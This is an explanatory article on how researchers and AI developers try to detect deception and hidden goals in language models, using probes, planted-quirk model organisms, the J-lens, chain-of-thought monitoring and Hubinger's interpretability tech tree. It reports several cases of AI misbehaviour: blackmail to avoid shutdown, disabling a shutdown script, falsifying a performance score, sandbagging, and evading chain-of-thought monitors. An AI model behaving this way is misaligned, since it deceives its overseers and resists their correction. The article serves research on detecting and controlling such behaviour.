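Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. In one test from a collection called MASK, a model plays a guard at a secret facility. The president asks whether the documents are safe, and the model's instructions imply that they aren't. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the guard's posture. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write instructions like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, as an actor does on stage, without deceiving anyone.

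A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning, whereas it dropped its MASK roles almost as soon as someone told it to stop role-playing. It may therefore have believed the prompt, in which case a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" a lie would be wrong.

These problems affect the probe studies too. Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) and Parrack et al. (2025) both tested detectors on a scene in which a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If the bot trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. A probe that does well on this test can detect a lie told within the scene. That could be useful, but it doesn't show that the probe would detect a model that was deceiving its developers.

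Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem:

- A detector could look for any statement that the model believes to be false. This would cover many cases of strategic deception and be easier to study, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes.
- Researchers could rely on models that write down a plan to deceive. The label is then clear, but the detector may learn to recognise only plans that are written down.
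- They could fine-tune a model to hold a false belief, much as the attackers did with Haiku. This sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, especially if the belief is implausible, and checking it raises the same questions as before.
- They could study models that take actions, such as coding agents. What an agent does may contradict what it says, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. Even so, it can be hard to rule out a simpler explanation.

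Better labels might not be enough either. A probe can work in new situations only if deception leaves a similar trace in the activations each time. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each such move by searching through possible continuations, without any component that represents "discovered attack". If deception arises in a similar way, there may be no single feature for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues don't claim that this is so, but they object that no one can currently check. Probes trained on simple lies may turn out to work on strategic deception.

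### The same flaw, planted in different ways

Whether a tool finds a flaw in a model can depend on how researchers planted it, even when the flaw is the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in language models with about a billion parameters: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, which differed in the form of the training examples and in whether they included unrelated data. They repeated most of this work on a second base model, for a total of 61 models, then trained 96 more on text written by models that already had a quirk.

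A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also checked that an investigator who saw only ordinary outputs could rarely guess the quirk. Any remaining difference in how easily investigators find the quirk should come mainly from how it was planted.

One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An automated investigator using it found the correct quirk in an average of 41.1% of attempts when the researchers had trained the quirk into the model directly, and 16.3% when the model had learned it from another model's text. The average was 10.8% for the most realistic method, which changed part of the data that the original developers had used to teach the model which answers people prefer, and then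 repeated that stage of training.

The order of the training methods, from easiest to hardest to read, changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Earlier research had found that mixing in unrelated data makes a quirk harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues made eight such comparisons with the oracle, and the quirk became clearly harder to detect in two, clearly easier in two, and stayed about the same in four. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one family of models they tested this on, so the variation is unlikely to be noise.

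The strongest results also came from comparing the altered model with the original. A developer can often compare a model with an earlier checkpoint, but this helps only if the checkpoint doesn't already have the flaw. Outside auditors may have nothing to compare with. In the sandbagging game, the rules prohibited auditors from trying to identify the attackers' original models. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped the fastest team in Anthropic's audit, gave so little usable signal on these small models that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

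AuditBench (2026), another collection of models with planted behaviours, also varied the training methods. It found that some versions were easier to read than others, but it did not explicitly match the versions on how strongly they showed the behaviour.

The percentages themselves won't carry over to a hidden goal in a large model, because they come from quirks about food and submarines in very small ones. The spread in detection rates between ways of making the models matters more, since a high rate on models made in one way is weak evidence about models made in another. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training is more like the flaws produced by the realistic method than those produced by the others. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways.

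A commenter in a forum discussion of Hubinger's work raised a problem that this wouldn't solve. Researchers use the same understanding of deception to build their tools and the models they test those tools on, so the kinds of deception the tools miss are likely to be the ones nobody thought to plant.

### Nanda's argument

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to accept the common argument that only interpretability can reliably expose a capable deceptive model. Such a model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, the argument goes, but faking its internal workings would be much harder. In 2025 he argued that this holds interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Critics of behavioural testing are right that a model can behave well for the wrong reasons, but interpretability has equally serious problems, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

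Some of his reasons are that sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained and that there is no list of true features to check them against. He adds that models seem to contain some clean mechanisms along with many messy rules of thumb and half-learned behaviours. He guesses that deception is one of the clean mechanisms, but he isn't sure. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers might have to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%, and no one knows which. He is more hopeful that interpretability could help demonstrate deception when it is present, though failing to find it would be only weak evidence that it is absent.

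Nanda doubts that current lines of research will make any method highly reliable for systems far more capable than people. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is not very confident in this forecast, because AI systems may one day do thousands of years' worth of research in a short time. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead.

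He would still use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences whose mistakes are not closely related, as with the second detector above. Probes need little enough compute to run all the time, and an alarm could trigger a slower check, such as having another model read the first model's chain of thought. Interpretability could also help to explain strange behaviour that someone has already noticed, or to tell whether a model passed a test only because it recognised the test.

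One reply was that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run just that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Nanda agreed that this might help if it were possible, but worried that unwanted mechanisms could survive inside features that people thought they understood. Another researcher doubted it was possible, and knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the small piece of a model it described.

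Nanda is quite hopeful about one alternative, reading the chain of thought, but one critic thinks future models may well reason in a form people can't read. The same critic doubts that evidence from inside a model would convince anyone who hadn't also seen the model misbehave. If so, a developer might correctly detect deception and still fail to persuade others to act on it.

Interpretability may also be more useful on commercial chatbots, because companies put much more effort into training them to sound friendly and honest than researchers put into a model organism. Haiku didn't reveal its objective when asked directly, but sometimes did when auditors wrote the first words of its answer. Such techniques may work much worse on a commercial chatbot, whose activations could then be more trustworthy than its answers. This seems plausible, but only as long as developers don't also train on what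 their interpretability tools report, which would put the same pressure on the activations.

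## What do developers conclude from these methods about the models they release?

When developers release a large model, they usually publish a system card that describes their tests and conclusions. Several cards from 2026 include evidence from inside the model, often to check whether it behaves well for the right reasons.

### What Anthropic looks for inside its models

In April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside summary of the system card, lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, Anthropic also sampled transcripts from the later part of training and looked for features linked to deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without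 doing the task properly). This is closer to watching a flaw develop than inspecting only the finished model would be.

Before staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to run about a dozen assessments. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But it missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic noticed only while monitoring the model's internal use (*Section 4a*). The team used many methods, so these results don't measure how well the autoencoder worked.

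Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". This finding is useful because accidental and knowing violations need different remedies. However, a representation of rule-breaking can be active without affecting what the model does, so "aware" may overstate the evidence.

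Anthropic's main claim about Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, rests on the model's behaviour. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the company's best scores so far on an automated audit that puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company had raised this rating from "very low" three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which it could identify from the models' behaviour without examining their internals.

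METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests AI systems, examined whether Opus 5.5 could greatly accelerate AI research, but did not attempt to assess its alignment. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic includes a section on contamination and "Goodharting" that considers whether its own training could have spoiled its evidence.

### When a model recognises the test

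Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Mythos 5 also recognised tests at a significant rate but did not always say so, which means someone who read only its reasoning would miss some cases.

Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and repeated their audit, to find out how much recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. According to the results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly compliance with harmful system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and help with misuse. Results on other evaluations changed little.

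Anthropic offered two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz objects that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active when real users attempt misuse. The suppression was also incomplete. It made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but, on at least some measures, had little effect on the model's unstated awareness of being tested.

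### Reading words that a model might say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects what the model produces later. Let h_ℓ,t be the activations at layer ℓ and position t in a text, and h_final,t′ those at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The lens uses the average slope

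J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where E is an average over positions and 1,000 texts. The researchers multiply an activation by J_ℓ and pass the result to the model's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. An auditor then reads the tokens with the highest scores.

Averaging separates a general tendency from a one-off effect. Suppose a push of 0.1 along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, which average to 2, so the lens associates that direction with "spider". If the slopes were 3 and −3, the average would be zero.

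Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens picks out the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which one theory in neuroscience describes as a small store of information that the brain's specialised processes share and that a person can report and reason with. They don't claim that language models share the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

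Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a test of whether these patterns affect the model's reasoning. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6.

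### What an auditor can learn from the lens

Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scene where it works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

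The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this kind. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scene was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 (7%). Without the lens, an auditor who treated the 180 original runs as independent might have used the 3/n rule to put the blackmail rate below about 1.7%. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

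The lens also helped to interpret misbehaviour that was already visible in the transcript. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that recorded it. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the change and "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

Two model organisms gave clearer signals. One was the Claude model that Anthropic had trained to give answers that reward models score highly. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its replies, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the flaw. The other had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The lens showed "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests but not on other requests, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed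 the problem.

The J-lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. A more serious gap is that well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned behaviour with enough practice might also bypass the J-space. If a maze model had collected coins in millions of training runs, the lens might no longer show "coins" when the model turned towards them.

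Developers can also change the J-space through training. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing these representations reversed most of the improvement, which shows that they affected behaviour. But after such training, the appearance of "honest" in the lens is no longer independent evidence that a model is honest.

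### OpenAI and the chain of thought

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect misbehaviour from that text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability has fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

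Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations and sometimes commit sabotage without being detected. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganography (hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text), so it infers that Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on how well OpenAI can detect steganography, since well-hidden reasoning would look like ordinary text.

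OpenAI also argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the decrease could come from Astra revealing less of its misbehaviour there. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, though it still wants to preserve monitorability.

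Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

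### Probes on users' conversations

Google DeepMind has used interpretability for the narrower task of detecting misuse. In January 2026, its researchers reported that their work had informed the use of probes for this purpose in public versions of Gemini. They tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs worked less well on long inputs than on short ones, so the researchers changed the design and used more varied training data. They also combined the probes with a slower classifier based on a language model, which improved accuracy with little extra computation. The probes help to decide whether to block a particular conversation, but they don't test whether Gemini has a hidden goal.

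### "None found" and "none there"

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model's alignment in unusually definite terms. The table compares that description with other conclusions, some of which do not come from interpretability.

| Model | Property | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent misaligned goals | No evidence found |
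| Claude Mythos 5 | Awareness of breaking rules | Signs that it is present |
| Claude Opus 5 | New concerning alignment properties | The model "shows" none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ability to develop novel cyberattacks | "No indication" |
| GPT-6 Astra | Steganography in its reasoning | No evidence seen |

Only the wording for Opus 5 comes close to a claim of absence, and it is relative to earlier models. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated "very low", but less than six weeks later it raised its general rating to "low". Such a comparison carries over any mistake about the earlier model. The practice seems to have continued, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November review (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section headed "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta".

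None of these conclusions is a worst-case guarantee, and a report that nobody found a flaw is weak evidence unless the search was thorough.

### The case for approving uses instead of models

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to use an AI system shouldn't depend on whether people understand its internals. It focuses on areas such as health care, credit and criminal justice. It accepts that mechanistic evidence is useful but objects to making it the deciding condition.

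A model's ability varies between similar tasks. In a field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. Konrad and colleagues conclude that models should be approved for particular uses. They note that societies license surgeons without knowing how each surgeon's brain reaches a decision, relying instead on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Internal knowledge also may not lead to better outputs. In one clinical study, the gap between how well hazards could be detected from a model's activations and how well the model identified them in its responses was 53 points.

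Their proposed reporting standard, Verification Coverage, has six components:

- Domain coverage is how much of the actual use falls within the approved area.
- Verifier strength is whether someone can check the outputs, and whether the checks still work as the model approaches the overseer's ability.
- Monitoring maturity is whether the deployer can detect failures and changes after release.
- Accountability clarity means that a named party is responsible.
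- Contestability means that people affected by a decision can get reasons and appeal.
- Revocation readiness means that there are agreed conditions and procedures for withdrawing the system.

Each component gets a score v of 0 or 1, and the overall result is the lowest score:

VC_min = min(v₁, …, v₆).

If a hospital's system has everything required except a way for patients to appeal, its average score is 5/6 but its minimum is 0, so the hospital is not allowed to use it. With a score of 1, the responsible institution may consider the system but doesn't have to approve it.

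The standard suits uses where people can see mistakes and correct them. It offers less protection against a deceptive model that waits for a rare trigger, because withdrawing the model after the trigger appears might be too late. Konrad and colleagues recognise that a model can undermine an evaluation by detecting it, and they recommend using several independent kinds of evaluator. Existing institutions often fall short of the proposed standard. In one review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States, only 9.0% of the documents included a forward-looking study of safety after release.

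### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal to reliably detect most model problems through interpretability by 2027. Anthropic has made progress since then. It examines activations when it audits new models, and has found cases where models recognized that they were being tested but did not say so.

The public evidence from late 2026 doesn't suggest that Anthropic is close to the goal of detecting "most" model problems. Its early assessment of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviours, even though the team included interpretability researchers. It is also hard to know when a tool has met that goal, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in any released model.

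## Must the easier levels be solved before the harder ones?

Hubinger arranged his eight levels as a "tech tree", a diagram with arrows from each level to the levels that require it. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, he argues that researchers will fully solve the higher levels only by fully solving the ones they depend on, so the lowest levels were probably the most important to work on in 2022. If he is right, someone who wants to detect deception should start by learning to explain individual components; otherwise, years of work on components might contribute little to that goal.

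### What each level needs

| Level | Needs | Hubinger's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Training process, parts | 1 | Nobody can explain how a model changes without understanding it at some point in training |
| 3. Robust to training, parts | 2 | To stop gradient descent from exploiting a tool, researchers have to understand the changes it makes |
| 4. Inspection, whole model | 1 | People who don't know what it looks like to understand a part will easily fool themselves about the whole |
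| 5. Training process, whole model | 2 and 4 | It combines the two |
| 6. Robust to training, whole model | 3 and 5 | Controlling the whole starts with controlling the parts, and level 5 tools could follow each update |
| 7. Training process, deceptive models | 5 | It is the same task without the assumption that the model isn't evading the tools |

Level 8 extends level 6 to deceptive models in the same way. Hubinger claims that solving the earlier levels is necessary for solving each later one, but not that it is sufficient.

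Some of these dependencies are true by definition. A tool that works on every model also works on the non-deceptive ones, so anyone who reaches level 7 has also reached level 5. But this doesn't mean they had to solve level 5 first. Someone who proves that the area of any triangle is half its base times its height has also proved it for right-angled triangles, even if they didn't start with those. The claims that matter for planning research are those where solving the easier level is a means to solving the harder one, mainly from level 1 to level 4 and from level 2 to level 3.

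Hubinger is not very worried about the step from level 1 to level 4. Developers could explain more and more of a model until every part is explained, then check the property directly. He expects it to be easier to reach level 3 first and then train a model to be readable everywhere. He also thinks researchers can make progress on level 4 without working on levels 1 to 3 first, for instance through auditing games.

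The evidence on this step is mixed. The compact proofs for small networks depended on someone first working out what the attention head did, which supports Hubinger's view. But he also counted early work on heuristic arguments by ARC and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as progress on level 4. If ARC's estimators worked on trained networks, they would support claims about a whole model's behaviour, though not its mechanisms, without anyone understanding its parts.

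Hubinger doesn't expect the dependencies to hold cleanly in practice, because the levels aren't all-or-nothing. He still expects progress on a lower level to speed up progress on the levels that depend on it. That claim is much weaker than saying one level requires another, and it is hard to refute, since almost any knowledge about neural networks might speed up other work on them.

### Why robust tools might depend on understanding training

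The step from 2 to 3 is the most distinctive claim in the tree. Suppose the maze model has a coin detector that outputs 1. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight of 2 and adds the result to the score for turning towards the coins. A tool measures coin-seeking by reading the detector's output, and the developer penalises that reading. Gradient descent could shrink the output to 0.1. If some faulty mazes still reward collecting coins, it could also raise the weight to 20. The detector would then still add 2 to the score, but the tool's reading would have fallen by 90%.

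A developer who sees only the readings would think the training had nearly worked, but one who understands the individual updates would notice the weight rising whenever the reading fell, and could reject those updates. Hubinger argues that someone who knows why gradient descent changed a parameter can tell whether the change was a real improvement or exploited a flaw in the tool.

In the same example, the developer could avoid having to watch the training by making the tool measure the output multiplied by the weight, which stays at 2 under rescaling. But gradient descent might then spread the coin-seeking over fifty other components that the tool doesn't read. The developer would then need either a better definition of what to measure or a way to follow the updates to all fifty.

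Experiments since 2022 suggest that some robustness is possible without level 2. In Cundy and Gleave's study, training with an accurate lie detector and a limit on how far the model could drift produced mostly honest models, although nobody tracked what each update did. But the study covered only one kind of lie, and the detector read a frozen copy of the model. Level 3 requires tools that keep working during training for most properties of a model's parts.

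Hubinger suggested more direct tests. One is to train a small model so that all its attention heads count as copying heads by a metric associated with heads that copy words, then check whether the model only copies or also does other things that the metric misses. A more demanding goal is to train on a metric to remove a feature that otherwise appears in every model. Running the first test with and without an account of the updates would show how much that account helps.

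### Looking for natural boundaries instead

The commenter who preferred the names "partial" and "comprehensive" disagreed with both steps. He expected that understanding training would help little in making tools robust, and that partial insight would leave most of the hard parts of a worst-case guarantee unsolved. He thought both goals needed a different approach from the start.

His first requirement for a worst-case guarantee is a way to find a network's natural internal boundaries. These would divide it into chunks that affect the rest of the network only through a narrow channel. The technical term is a Markov blanket. If A is everything inside a chunk, C is everything outside it and B is the channel, then

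P(A, C | B) = P(A | B) · P(C | B),

which means that anyone who knows the state of the channel learns nothing more about the inside of the chunk by looking at the outside.

Such boundaries would greatly reduce the number of combinations to check. At a million checks per second, examining every group of three among a million features would take more than 5,000 years. Suppose the features fall into 1,000 chunks of 1,000, and each chunk communicates with the others through only ten of its features. Researchers could then check the groups within each chunk and the groups among the 10,000 connecting features, about 330 billion in total, in under four days. To claim that something is absent, researchers need this kind of argument, because it gives a reason for skipping the other combinations.

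The next step would be to connect what the chunks represent to things in the world that people recognise. Both steps draw on the idea of natural abstractions, which concerns the information about one part of a system that still matters far away from it. John Wentworth described his research programme on this idea in episode 15 of the AXRP podcast (2022). The commenter also mentioned a narrower option: defining goals, search and models of the world mathematically, well enough to recognise the dangerous kinds wherever they occur. He was sceptical that this would make AI safe.

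These are proposals, and the calculation above assumes what researchers would have to establish. In an ordinary transformer, every layer reads from and writes to the same list of activations, so there may be no narrow channels to find. A nearly closed boundary is also a problem, because a small leak could be enough for a mechanism with a rare trigger. Hubinger welcomed the disagreement and encouraged others to make their own trees.

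Robert Kirk, a doctoral student at University College London, doubted the step from 1 to 4 for another reason. One hope is to train an AI system to imitate human interpretability researchers, then have it explain the rest of the model. Kirk pointed out that this assumes the remaining parts are about as easy to explain as those people have already explained. If they are much harder, a system that learned from the easy parts may not explain them correctly.

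### Does a deceptive model have to be watched from the start?

Kirk also asked why the tree has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model. Hubinger had argued that, with a good enough understanding of training, developers could always see a model planning how to evade them. Kirk replied that this would make such understanding sufficient for reading a deceptive model, but doesn't show that it is necessary. He thought it risky to leave out a level because of an intuition, since new information could easily change the tree.

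The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a separate argument that could fill part of this gap. If some trained networks are unreadable, as the cryptographic argument suggests, no method that starts from their final weights will work on them. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms in the weights.

Passwords are a helpful comparison. A well-designed website stores only a scrambled version of a password. Nobody can feasibly recover a strong password from that version, but anyone who watched the user type the password knows it.

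ARC wants the explanation that its estimator uses to include whatever the model learns. Suppose a model discovers that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and no person knows this. An estimator that had recorded the fact during training could account for it when calculating the risk of a catastrophe. ARC's researcher accepts that this approach is loosely like training a second model that is honest by design.

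The form of the record is still an open question, but ARC's current guess involves compression. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned without any human games, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce all its weights. Running that program would take as long as the original training, so ARC imagines a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

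Almost all of this is only argument. The cryptographic limit depends on unproved assumptions and applies to weights that someone has deliberately scrambled. ARC presents the claim that monitoring is necessary for robust tools as something "we believe". Its successful estimates are mostly for random networks, which haven't learned any structure to record. An ARC researcher says they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about describing structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

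The password comparison is also imperfect, because a user types a password in readable form before the website scrambles it, while gradient descent never starts from a readable program. If a mechanism builds up over thousands of tiny updates, each spread over billions of weights, it may never be easier to read during training than at the end. It is mildly encouraging that researchers could follow the wave mechanism from checkpoint to checkpoint as it gradually grew during grokking, though they could do so only after they had understood the finished network.

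Hubinger and ARC both conclude that developers have to watch training, but for different reasons. Hubinger worries that a model might hide its plans, while ARC worries that the weights might be unreadable even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

### Tools that work only on honest models

Levels 4 to 6 assume that the model isn't deceptive. Suppose that, out of 100 models, 85 don't seek coins, ten seek them openly and five seek them secretly. A perfect level 4 tool catches the ten open coin-seekers but can't distinguish the five deceptive models from the 85 that don't seek coins. All 90 pass, and 5.6% of them are deceptive, which is the problem that developers worry about most. Developers therefore have to rule out deception before they can rely on level 4, and ruling it out seems to require level 7.

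One critic of interpretability tools suggested skipping the lower levels and training a deception detector directly on models. A tool summarises a model for an overseer, and any summary leaves things out. A deceptive model that understands the tool could hide its plans in what the summary omits. If the tool were good enough to prevent this, the critic argued, it could identify deception without the overseer. Training such a detector needs labelled examples of deceptive models, which nobody has, and some reason to expect the detector to work on models unlike the examples.

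Hubinger replied that developers have already lost if they must be able to judge any finished model they are given, and that they should instead steer training away from the conditions in which a model could become deceptive. The critic thought this too pessimistic unless the model is much smarter than its overseers.

Hubinger proposes precursor checking, in which developers with level 6 tools train against something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, rather than looking for deception itself. They do this while the model is still honest and the tools still work. A model that never considers what happens later has no reason to give up anything now for a later opportunity.

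This avoids the circularity by working step by step. A network with random weights has no plans, so it isn't deceptive when training starts. If the tools find no precursor at one check, and a model without one can't become deceptive before the next check, the tools will still be valid then. The same reasoning covers every check until training ends. In a related idea from Hubinger's earlier work, an older version of the model that developers already trust oversees the newer one.

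Catching the precursor to deception in time requires short intervals between checks and tools that can detect it. If the precursor is present for three checks before deception develops, and each check independently has a 90% chance of finding it, there is a 0.1% chance that all three will miss it. But if the tool cannot detect that form of the precursor, it will miss it every time.

The precursor also has to be necessary for deception. Hubinger acknowledges that a model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself, so that together they behave like one long-range planner. Developers could choose a precursor closer to the definition of a deceptive model, such as an objective that extends across weight updates. That is necessary by definition but probably about as hard to detect as deception. A precursor that is easy to measure is more likely to be absent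 from some deceptive models.

Training away the precursor may also be commercially difficult, because useful systems may need it. A model that works on a software project for several days has to plan several days ahead. A developer who trained this ability away would have a safer model that few customers wanted, and might be tempted to settle for a less reliable precursor.

Even if a tool reached level 7, researchers would still need evidence that it had. In a later forum discussion, one participant said that a method could always work on deceptive models without anyone having good reason to believe it does. Another thought that good enough model organisms could provide that reason, but that the existing "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave after a trigger, were nowhere near good enough.

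### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025, researchers at two companies published opposing views of what to work on. They disagree partly about whether the path from level 1 to level 4 is worth following. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Neel Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because it was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. The team now starts from a specific safety problem and measures success by a "proxy task", an objective test on a current model that should track progress on the real problem. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

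The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them largely by how well they reconstructed activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given improvement would let people do. Tests on tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It still considers autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

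Its main example of success is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a partial understanding of the model and derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so directly caused some of the increase, though the team doubts this.

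Sometimes the team doesn't look inside the model. While solving math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

One project the team supervised is directly relevant to Hubinger's tree. It aimed to stop a model from learning a misleading cue found in every training example, without changing the data. During fine-tuning, the researchers removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations so the model couldn't learn to rely on them. This controlled what the model learned without fully explaining the training updates, but only for concepts the researchers had identified beforehand.

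On the tree, the pragmatic programme stays at partial insight and applies it to the most capable models. The team concentrates on a network's clearer mechanisms and is willing to ignore the messy rules of thumb or put limits on their effects. That is reasonable for explaining a behaviour someone has noticed, but it means giving up on showing that a mechanism is absent.

### The ambitious programme

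OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for his team. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and can mislead, while a debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that methods people understand are more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before they fail.

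Gao's evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. The circuit that researchers found in 2022 for choosing the right name in the John-and-Mary task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In newer work at OpenAI, circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity have about half a dozen channels and neurons. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the approach, which is to train models in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which makes the computations simpler and easier to trace.

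The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the older circuit came from an ordinary model and the new ones come from models that OpenAI trained to be readable. Gao acknowledges this, and also that neurons picked at random from the new models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover the random neurons too. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests that Gao and his colleagues can devise. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

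Making most of a network's weights zero resembles the route to level 4 that Hubinger considered easiest, which was to make a model readable throughout before checking it. It might also make natural boundaries easier to find, because fewer connections would cross any line drawn through the network.

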